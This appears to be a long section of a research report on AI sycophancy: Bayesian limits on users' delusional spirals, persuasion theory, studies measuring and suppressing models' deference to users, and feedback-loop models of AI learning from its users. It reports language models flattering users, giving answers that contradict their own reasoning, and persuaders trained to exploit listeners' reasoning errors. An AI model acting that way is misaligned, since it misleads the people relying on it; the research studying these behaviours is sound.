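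The ceiling holds for conversations of any length and also for the truthful sycophant. It limits the average over π, so the rate at a particular value can be higher. If chatbots' real sycophancy rates were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, where the simulations found an excess of spirals, the ceiling would be about 2.5%. More than a quarter of naive users eventually spiral, averaged over all values of π.

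In general, the ceiling is the user's prior odds on the falsehood divided by 99, so someone who starts out 90% sure of it has a ceiling of 9%.

### Do warnings fail?

Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns may reduce delusional spirals but probably won't eliminate them. The simulations support this, but they don't show that warnings fail, because in the model, learning that the chatbot might flatter removes almost all of the danger. Most of the remaining risk comes with any imperfect evidence, even from an impartial chatbot.

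They reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". This is a good reason to care about a small excess over the baseline. But the model's percentages can't simply be multiplied by a billion, because they describe someone who starts out undecided about a dangerous falsehood and then discusses it for up to 100 rounds. Few users are in that position at any one time.

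The larger worry is that a warning won't make a real person reason like the informed user, who knows how strong each fact is, how the chatbot chooses its replies and how likely each value of π is. The informed user also assumes that π stays the same, but Huang and Zhang found that models followed the user's opinion much more on stories where the models' own verdicts were unstable. A user who tests a chatbot on questions with clear answers could rightly conclude that it doesn't flatter her there, and then trust it too much on the questions where it does.

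In the best-known cases, suspicion alone didn't stop users from spiralling further. Chat transcripts show that Eugene Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy, as did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical while others accepted it or even liked it.

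Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found the same split in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested for flattery by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to another chatbot. These tests are better than the informed user's method, which is only to state opinions in proportion to her belief in them and wait for a pattern. Other users, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out the affirmation, so a warning gives them no information that would change their minds.

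Experiments on warnings also disagree. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people who then talked with a model that was trying to change their beliefs. The difference may be that people can resist when they know someone is trying to change their minds, whereas a flatterer encourages them to believe what they already wanted to believe.

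### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a famous result in economics, in which a persuader succeeds even though his audience knows what he is doing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

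The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees that someone has been implicated, the likelihood ratio is 7/3, so her odds of guilt go from 3:7 to 1:1, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

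The prosecutor hasn't changed the judge's average belief. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to 30%. He gains because her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches a threshold. He brings as many defendants as possible just up to it. To do this, he has to leave her certain of innocence in the other cases, but she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. The investigation doesn't help her, because she gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking.

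The same inequality limits the prosecutor and the sycophant. The chance that the listener's belief crosses the threshold when the claim is false is at most the prior odds on the claim divided by the odds at the threshold. For the judge, this limit is 3/7 divided by 1, and the prosecutor's investigation reaches it. If the judge convicted only at 99% certainty, he could get her to convict at most 0.4% of innocent defendants. A fully informed listener is easiest to persuade when she acts on weak evidence, so the comparison gives less cause for alarm about catastrophic spirals than about everyday decisions that people make when they think a claim is only slightly more likely than not.

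### Where the comparison breaks down

The judge and the informed user are alike in one important respect. Knowing the source's strategy protects their average beliefs, but it doesn't stop them from crossing a threshold more often than they would with a different source.

Otherwise the two situations are quite different. The prosecutor always wants the same verdict and designs his investigation with the judge's reasoning in mind, and the judge knows his full strategy. The sycophant has no target belief. It picks each reply to please a naive user, even when it is talking to an informed one, who has to infer π.

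Another difference is that the prosecutor commits to his plan, which works because he can't alter the results after seeing them. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where commitment is realistic, such as drug trials that companies must register in advance. They also show that a persuader who can commit does at least as well as he would under any other rules of communication, so their result is an upper bound on how well a persuader who can't commit can do.

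*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a case in between, which is closer to Chandra's chatbot. In its example, a central bank issues its official report with some probability and otherwise issues whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm that reads it can't tell which it has received. Suppose the prosecutor could similarly replace the investigation's outcome with a finding of guilt, with some probability. If this happens less than 3/7 of the time (about 43%), he can still get convictions in 60% of cases by ordering a more accurate investigation. Above 43%, even a perfect investigation can't make his reports credible enough, and the judge acquits everyone. A persuader with a fixed goal can therefore lose all his influence when his reports become slightly less reliable.

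### Language models as persuaders

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that Bayesian persuasion is the wrong model for AI advisers, which see the facts before they speak and can't commit to a policy that anyone could verify. They prefer the theory of cheap talk, in which an adviser can say anything without penalty. In their test, a language model sees a number between 0 and 1 and has an incentive to make the listener guess slightly too high. In theory, such an adviser can credibly convey only a rough range. If its preferred guess is 0.12 above the true number, it can convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.26.

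The eight models tested revealed far more than that. They typically stated the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. This kind of distortion is easy to correct because its size and direction are constant. Flattery changes direction with the user's opinion, so subtracting a constant can't correct it.

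Other researchers use Bayesian persuasion to measure or improve how well models persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for a claim, and a smaller model rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised support by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. These gains are hard to attribute to Bayesian persuasion alone. If the ratings were proportional to belief, a Bayesian listener who knew the persuader's strategy would have the same rating on average after hearing the arguments as before. The smaller model was probably giving one-sided arguments too much weight.

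*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without prior commitment by having the persuader describe its own honesty. In one example, a car seller says that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying and a 20% chance he is being honest. Taken literally, this makes his praise for the car very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Yet when DeepSeek-V3.1 used a version of this method that spelled out the calculations, the models it addressed accepted its proposals 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple appeal to their preferences. Nothing in the method forces the persuader to describe its honesty accurately, so the listener still needs to know how far to trust that description.

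A listener can also use her knowledge of the game to demand better evidence. *Information Bargaining* (2025) treats persuasion as a negotiation, and uses language models to test whether a listener who understands the game can adopt a more sophisticated rule for when to act. In the courtroom example, suppose the judge could commit to convicting only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor's best investigation would then implicate all 30 guilty defendants but only about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would be right 97% of the time instead of 70%. A chatbot user can also raise her threshold, but a sycophantic chatbot has no fixed goal that would lead it to offer better evidence in return.

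Persuaders that train against ideal reasoners may also be less effective against real ones. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games between a prosecution and a court. They simulated courts that updated by Bayes' rule, and others that clung to their initial view or gave the evidence too much or too little weight. Small models that trained against this mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that trained only against Bayesian courts. The ceiling of 1 in 99 protects only a listener who updates correctly, and a persuader can learn to exploit other listeners' errors.

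## When an AI should move towards the user

So far, this report has covered how the user updates. The AI should update too, because the user often knows things that it doesn't, such as what her doctor said or what happened when she ran its code. An AI that never moved towards its users would keep making mistakes that they could have corrected. Sycophancy is only the part of this movement that goes beyond what the evidence in the user's statement justifies.

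### How far to move

Suppose an AI is 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, which is odds of 4:1. The user says the answer is no. On questions like this she is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.7 for "yes", so the AI's odds should fall to 12:7, or about 63%. It should sound less sure but still say yes. If it drops to 30%, it has divided its odds by 9.3 when her statement justified dividing them by only 2.3, and the extra factor of 4 is sycophancy.

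If the user were right 90% of the time, the AI's confidence in its answer should fall to 31%, and it should change its answer. If she were right half the time, its confidence shouldn't change. In general, the AI should change its answer only when her reliability is higher than its initial confidence.

The corrections for shared sources and repetition also apply to the AI. If the user got her opinion from an article that the AI has also learned from, her statement is weaker evidence, or perhaps no evidence at all. If she says "no" two more times without giving a reason, the AI should stay at 63%. Treating each repetition as new evidence would lower that to 42% and then to 24%.

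### The same claim from somebody else

One way to distinguish sycophancy from updating is to give the AI the same claim twice, once as the user's opinion and once as a stranger's. If the AI has no reason to think the user is a better judge than the stranger, the two opinions are equally good evidence. If it still moves further towards the claim when the user is the one who holds it, it must be responding to whose opinion it is.

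In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to measure sycophancy. They asked language models to predict how unfinished conversations would end, and to judge whether actions were moral or socially acceptable. Each question came with a piece of evidence, such as the country where the action took place. The models first gave a probability based on the evidence alone. They then gave a probability after reading that a person with a common first name believed in the outcome because of this evidence, and another after reading the same sentence with "I believe".

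The table shows how far the average answer moved, in natural log-odds.

| Model | Shift towards a stranger's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models shifted further when an opinion was the user's than when it was a stranger's. The difference multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for the smallest model, but by only 1.08 for GPT-4o mini. Without the comparison to a stranger, GPT-4o mini's entire shift of 0.40 would have looked like sycophancy, although four-fifths of it also appeared with the stranger's opinion.

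Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models followed Bayes' rule given their own probability estimates. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and gives the evidence a 60% chance if the outcome happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. After learning the evidence, its estimate for the outcome should rise to 57%. This check doesn't require a known correct answer, so it works even for moral questions. The models typically missed their own Bayesian answer by about 30 percentage points, and on average the user's opinion hardly changed this error. Moving further towards the user necessarily increased the error when a model had already overshot its Bayesian answer, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough.

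The weak point of this second measure is its target, a Bayesian answer that gives the user's opinion no weight, even though Atwell and colleagues begin by saying that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. Ignoring the opinion may be about right when the user's only stated reason is a fact the model already has, but it would be wrong when the user knows the people in the conversation.

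Fine-tuning the smallest model on its own most Bayesian answers reduced its extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But its shift towards strangers rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so most of that reduction occurred because the model began to defer to everybody.

### Whether the user is special

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers have overstated the user's role. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed an acquaintance with no credentials, which agrees with the stranger test. But they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. When the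 user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

The models also followed a source more often when told it was right 90% of the time than when told it was right 50% or 20% of the time. This is the direction Bayes' rule requires. Even a source that is right 20% of the time deserves some weight if a question has ten options, because random guessing would be right only 10% of the time.

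Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, also found that four small open models gave the user less credit than a reference. When a model had answered wrongly, they showed it a note containing the relevant facts. The note corrected 54% to 64% of wrong answers when they called it a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when they introduced the same text with "I think".

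To test whether the models were trying to please someone, Shapira and colleagues told them in some trials that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount either way. The models had processed this information, because they used it in a side task where the best choice depended on who would receive the reply.

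This makes it unlikely that the models were inferring what the reader wanted to hear, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from. Training on people's approval could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight in general, and the tendency would then persist even when no user was present.

Models can also overreact to advice that doesn't come from a user. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave a model advice from another language model and told it how accurate the adviser was. The model gave more weight than an ideal Bayesian would to advice that contradicted it, but not significantly more to advice that agreed. So some of what looks like flattery when a user objects may be an overreaction to objections from any source.

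### Why reducing sycophancy can reduce useful updating

If deference to users is ordinary updating with the wrong weights, a developer who reduces deference may also reduce the updating that users need. Shapira and colleagues compared models on questions that came with a suggested answer, half of them correct and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet's rose to 98%.

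Opus's caution isn't necessarily a fault. Anyone could make up the professor in such a prompt, and the value of second-hand evidence depends on the honesty of the person reporting it. Still, we can't tell from a low sycophancy score alone whether a model is discerning or stubborn.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers it learns in training, that contributed most to giving in to the user, and set them to zero. When a user challenged its answer, Llama then gave in on 49% of questions, down from 85%. Its scores on general tests barely changed, and zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random had almost no effect on sycophancy.

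However, both models also became less responsive to good corrections. The table shows how far, in natural log-odds, a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer before and after the change.

| Model and claim | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user's false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen, user's false claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
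| Qwen, reliable source's correct claim | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

The intervention weakened the useful response more than the harmful one in Llama but did the opposite in Qwen, which suggests that how much of the useful response is lost depends on the model.

When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights they found in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original set. A search based on factual recall matched only about 1%. But repeated searches for sycophancy, using different examples, matched each other 85% of the time in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The two behaviours therefore share only some of their weights. The intervention didn't consistently reduce excessive praise or validation of the user's feelings, so these results apply to factual claims and may not extend to other kinds of flattery.

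Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off by training models to keep correct answers under pressure. Three of their four models then gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but became worse at correcting themselves on three of those sets. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but used a reference note to correct its mistakes 54 points less often. When it was trained on both skills together, it gave in 26 points less often on that task and corrected its mistakes slightly more often. However, joint training failed to improve both skills in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and question set.

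Ma and colleagues' test is a little unfair to models that update, because it looks only at questions where changing the answer was a mistake. In the message that applies pressure, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Ma and colleagues count this message as containing no information, but it does state an opinion. The models initially answered only about half of the questions correctly, and a model that can't reliably tell which of its answers are right should sometimes change its answer when a competent person disagrees.

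*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treats sycophancy and belief updating as more separable. It assumes that sycophancy affects only the answer an AI gives, not its belief. In support, the paper reproduces cases where an AI's written reasoning supports one answer and its last line gives the opposite. A developer could in principle fix this kind of sycophancy without changing how the AI updates its beliefs. But in the paper's model, an AI with no sycophancy always reports its own private signal, so it cannot learn from a user who is right.

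Rewarding honesty more than flattery might not be enough either. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that wrongly assumes its approval rates for flattery and honesty add up to 100%. If users approve of 60% of its flattering replies, it infers they would approve of only 40% of honest ones, so it keeps flattering them and never discovers that the true figure is 70%.

### Reports that return without new evidence

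An AI also needs to recognise when a message contains no new evidence, as when the user repeats her "no". Huang and colleagues tried to teach this with the rule that only distinct observations count, no matter how many reports repeat them.

In one of their prompts, the prior probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Under their formula, her report multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the probability to 85%. Cleo then reads Ava's report and passes it on without checking the valve, so the answer should stay at 85%. If Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once, had checked the valve himself and agreed with Ava, the answer should have risen to 94%.

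Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on groups of matched cases like these. One version of each model learned only from the correct probabilities. The other version learned from these too, but training also penalized it if its estimate changed when a report merely repeated an earlier one, or if its response to a new observation after a run of repeats differed from the Bayesian one. It received a smaller penalty if its estimate depended on the order of the reports.

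After eight relays that added no evidence, the ordinary versions' estimates had drifted by 1.01 log-odds units in Qwen and 1.11 in Phi, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 3. With the extra penalties, the drift was 0.09 in Qwen and 0.12 in Phi, a factor of about 1.1.

A model could pass this test by ignoring every new report, so the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, where one was a copy and the other a new measurement. The ordinary versions showed only about 3% and 7% of the difference that Bayes' rule requires, whereas the versions with extra penalties showed 78% and 77%. These versions had become more selective, which the attempts to suppress sycophancy often failed to achieve. However, they were much less accurate when the priors and track records differed from those in training.

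The more serious limitation is that the prompts included the source of every report, and this information was always correct. It is seldom available in real conversations. A user who pastes in a paragraph may not know that it began as an AI's summary of something she wrote. Huang and colleagues point out that an AI counts evidence twice if it mistakes a copy for a new observation, and discards evidence if it makes the opposite mistake. The problem should be easier within a single chat, where the AI can see that the user has already made the same objection.

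### A reliability that nobody knows

In the worked example, we assumed that the user is right 70% of the time. In practice nobody knows this number, and it changes with the subject, since someone can describe her own symptoms accurately and know nothing about pharmacology. The correct shift depends on this number, so it may be hard to judge by a Bayesian standard whether an AI moved too far.

Shapira and colleagues accept that the quantities in Bayes' rule are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. They use the rule as an ideal for judging updates and rely on clear cases, where an AI should reject a plainly false claim or accept a reliable correction. In less clear cases, they say how much weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the AI's role and the stakes.

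An AI that doesn't know how reliable a user is can average over the possibilities. If it thinks she is equally likely to be right 60% of the time or 80% of the time, it should treat a single statement from her as if she were right 70% of the time. The difficulty is choosing a starting estimate. Huang and colleagues' formula gives a source with no track record an average reliability of 50%, so her first statement wouldn't change the AI's belief at all. That seems too harsh when she is describing her own headaches.

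Botas and colleagues try to avoid the problem by removing the evidence. For the Pander Score, they chose questions about the world on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and had two other models screen out prompts that contained new evidence. Almost any movement towards the user is then excessive, however reliable she is in general. The screening models flagged few prompts and agreed only modestly on which to flag. Scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

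Another option is to calculate how reliable a user would have to be to justify the shift. In the worked example, falling from 80% to 30% would be justified only if she were right about 90% of the time. The same calculation can be applied to the Pander Score, although Botas and colleagues don't do it. At a score of 28, the highest for a current flagship model in conversation, a user who sounds 90% sure multiplies the model's odds by about 1.9 compared with one who sounds undecided. That would be correct if she were right 65% of the time, using information the model doesn't already have. At 70, the highest score when users assign a task, she would have to be right 82% of the time. Either figure could be too low for a user describing her own kitchen, but both look too high for questions on which she has nothing to add.

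## Feedback loops when an AI learns from its many users

An AI can learn from a user during a conversation, and its developer can also train later versions on what many users have written. In the second case, a user may get her own opinion back months later, mixed with other users' opinions, from a source that seems independent of her. Qiu and colleagues model the long-run effects of this loop. In their model, the users and the AI all combine evidence by Bayes' rule and none of them flatters another, but the group can still become certain of something false.

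### The lock-in model

The group tries to estimate a number μ, such as how much a medicine raises the risk of headaches. In each round, every user makes a private observation equal to μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Each belief is a normal distribution. Its mean is the holder's best estimate, and its precision (one divided by the variance) measures her confidence. If one observation has a precision of 1, ten independent observations together have a precision of 10.

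Each user has two beliefs. Her private belief rests only on her own observations. Her aggregate belief combines it with what the AI last told her, and this is the only one the AI sees. The AI combines the aggregate beliefs of all its users and broadcasts the result. Everyone uses the same rule:

new precision = private precision + trust × the other party's precision

With several sources, the last term becomes a sum. A trust of 1 leaves the other party's precision unchanged, and a trust of 0.1 divides it by ten. Qiu and colleagues write λ₁ for the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the AI. They put these numbers in a "trust matrix", with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker. Users don't talk to each other, so the entries for pairs of users are zero.

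The rule leads to double counting because the other party's information isn't independent. A user reports an observation to the AI, hears it back in the AI's broadcast, and adds it to a private belief that already includes it. She then reports the updated belief to the AI, which treats it as new evidence, so the observation counts again each time the cycle repeats. The AI makes a similar mistake by treating 100 users as 100 independent sources when all of them have been listening to it.

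### The threshold

With N agents in total, one AI and N − 1 users, a trip round the loop multiplies precision by

gain = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If the gain is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, so the private observations outweigh the echoes and everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If the gain is above 1, the echoes grow stronger and the group locks in. At exactly 1, estimates still converge to the truth, but users become overconfident on the way.

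With 100 users and one AI, the gain is 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, so trust only slightly above that level is enough for lock-in. With one user and one AI, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one of the two parties must give the other's belief more than full weight.

The low threshold for large groups depends on the AI adding up its users' precision. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI instead averages its users, so that λ₁ = 1 / (N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the gain is λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than fully. It isn't clear whether adding or averaging is closer to how training on user data works, and how much the threshold matters in practice depends on the answer.

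### Why early noise becomes permanent

These calculations use the model's equations but are not from the paper. Suppose there are 100 users, the gain is 2, and the AI makes no observations of its own. A user's precision is then the number of observations she has made plus twice her precision two rounds earlier, because the feedback loop takes two rounds. Her precision reaches 114 after 10 rounds, 4,072 after 20 and about 131,000 after 30. After 30 rounds, the users have made only 3,000 observations in total.

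Later observations pass through the feedback loop fewer times than earlier ones, and each missed pass halves an observation's weight. The first ten rounds therefore determine about 97% of the final estimate, however long the process continues. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, but confidence in the old evidence grows exponentially, so the noise in the first few rounds never averages out.

The theorem implies only that the estimate has zero probability of settling on exactly μ. In this example it typically ends up about 0.04σ away, because even the first few rounds pool hundreds of observations. A single user and an AI with the same gain would typically be off by 0.4σ. But after 30 rounds a user in the large group thinks her error is about 0.003σ, roughly fifteen times too small. For a large group, the main harm is therefore unwarranted certainty, unless the early observations share a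 bias. The model rules out such a bias by assuming independent noise, but if there were one, a loop like this would preserve a misconception that later evidence could have corrected.

The theorem as printed also contains a slip. It states that the estimate μ̂ fails to converge to μ, but the paper defines μ̂ as the average of an agent's private observations, which converges to μ no matter who trusts whom. The proof in the appendix is about the quantity that does lock in, ν̂, the mean of the aggregate belief. The proof also makes later noise fade faster than the updating rule implies, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

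### Trust that changes, and evidence from elsewhere

The basic model keeps trust constant. In the appendix, trust can differ between users and drift over time, as long as it changes slowly and the gain stays above some fixed number greater than 1. Neither version covers the most hopeful case, in which users trust the AI less because it turns out to be wrong, though users might not discover the error. In the example, a user can estimate μ from her own 30 observations only to within about 0.18σ, which is far too coarse to reveal an error of 0.04σ.

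A second objection is that AIs don't learn only from their users, since they can also run code or check a calculation. Qiu and colleagues list independent sources like these, and human fact-checking, among the forces that work against lock-in, but leave open how they interact with the loop. In the model, an independent source isn't enough by itself to prevent lock-in. The general equations already give every agent, including the AI, a new observation in each round, and the threshold is the same. Better early evidence makes the group settle closer to the truth, but a steady supply of evidence can't keep up with the loop's exponential growth. To escape lock-in, the AI would have to give its users' reports less weight or work out which of them go back to its own earlier answers.

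Giving each user a personal AI might help more than Qiu and colleagues think. By their own threshold, splitting one AI with 100 users into 100 separate pairs raises the mutual trust needed for lock-in from 0.1 to 1, although they say it would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of how people write, that diversity ends up lowest when everyone gets feedback from a shared model that learns from them, and highest when the feedback is personalised. A personal AI could still mislead its user by flattering her within a single conversation.

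### Simulated populations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that was played by the same model and had access to the group's opinions. They then stated their updated views, which a stronger model rated on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the average began near 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

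The prompts may explain why the groups ended up at the extremes. Qiu and colleagues told the agents that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an "unambiguous stance" in under ten words. The agents made no observations, and the questions had no agreed right answer. So the simulation shows opinions converging, but it can't show a false belief persisting despite evidence against it. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to add new evidence.

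Growing confidence drives the lock-in among users in the mathematical model, but language models may converge for a different reason. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of language-model agents locked in just as much when they couldn't see each other's confidence. Groups reached the correct answer if most of their agents started with it, but became confident in the wrong answer if most started out wrong. Increasing a group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. The agents seem to have followed the majority, which produces consensus without compounding precision.

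### Real users on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree of nested clusters. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a random pair. It equals 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

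If the loop reduces diversity, users' messages should become less varied over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the researchers included every concept, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more things, which would counteract any narrowing.

They also tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, since new versions have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Some other measures gave weaker results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, and one showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Among the most active 1% of users, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

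A change that occurs when the AI is updated is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences change smoothly. But a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from users. It might handle some subjects better or refuse more requests, which would change what people write about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments. The measure also tracks what people write about, while the model describes what they believe. Two users who argue opposite sides of a question could mention exactly the same concepts.

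### When people average opinions

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar loop with people who don't use Bayes' rule. They build on the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around her. Everyone receives one private signal at the start and no evidence after that. The AI's output is an average too:

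new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current opinions

A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees. The best estimate anyone could make is the plain average of the original signals, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the consensus.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group. The majority's signals should get 67% of the weight in the final consensus. The table shows the weight they get if the AI learns from the two groups in proportion to their size. The figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.

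| AI | Both groups give the AI 50% weight | Majority gives it 1%, minority 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% |
| Replaces 90% of its output each round | 69% | 88% |
| Replaces 1% of its output each round | 67% | 69% |

Without an AI, the majority's signals get too much weight because its members keep hearing them from each other. In the left-hand column, even the fast AI helps because it represents the groups fairly. In the right-hand column, members of the minority largely replace their own opinions with those of an AI that mostly repeats the majority's, while the majority ignores the AI. The slow AI does well in both columns because it keeps a record of what people thought before they influenced each other.

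A developer who knew that only the minority relied on the AI could correct for it. If the majority supplied only 30% of the fast AI's training weight, the majority's share in the right-hand column would fall from 88% to about 75%, which is better than having no AI. But the same setting would cut its share in the left-hand column to 41%, which is much worse. The paper's main theorem generalises this problem. Some choices of training weights beat having no AI across the whole range of reliance and segregation the paper considers, but practically none do if the AI updates faster than some threshold.

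The slow AI has an advantage only when there is no new evidence. Early evidence also dominates in the lock-in model, but there it causes the problem, because users keep making observations that should count. If the facts changed, an AI that preserved old opinions would be out of date.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that local AIs, each of which learns about one topic from the group that knows about it, always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. Part of this advantage arises because, in the model, people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and others average it in as though it were an informed opinion. A Bayesian would give those estimates no weight, so the benefit of keeping them out of the training data would be smaller.

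### Models with two stable states

In the lock-in model, confidence grows without limit, so no fixed amount of new evidence can undo it. In the two-state model of Ghosh and colleagues, the user's confidence levels off, so strong enough evidence from outside can push her from the delusional state into the other. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, the same researchers connect many such people in a social network and add a few well-connected "teachers", who move steadily towards the truth whatever others think. In simulations, these teachers pull the rest of the network out of the false state. If the teachers start out sufficiently mistaken, a few who change their minds quickly work better than many who do so slowly. This comparison assumes that doubling the teachers' speed is as hard as doubling their share of the network's connections, and the researchers don't fit this model to data about people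 either.

### Loops in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on such loops came before these models. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. Another 50 people first judged faces on their own and called 49.9% of sets sad. They then saw the network's answer after each judgement, and called an average of 56.3% of sets sad, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. Because they judged each set before seeing the network's answer for it, they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

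The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture gives little information about which label it will get, the safest guess is the more common label. The network showed a 3% bias when trained on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards sad, but it classified every set as sad when trained on random labels with the same tilt.

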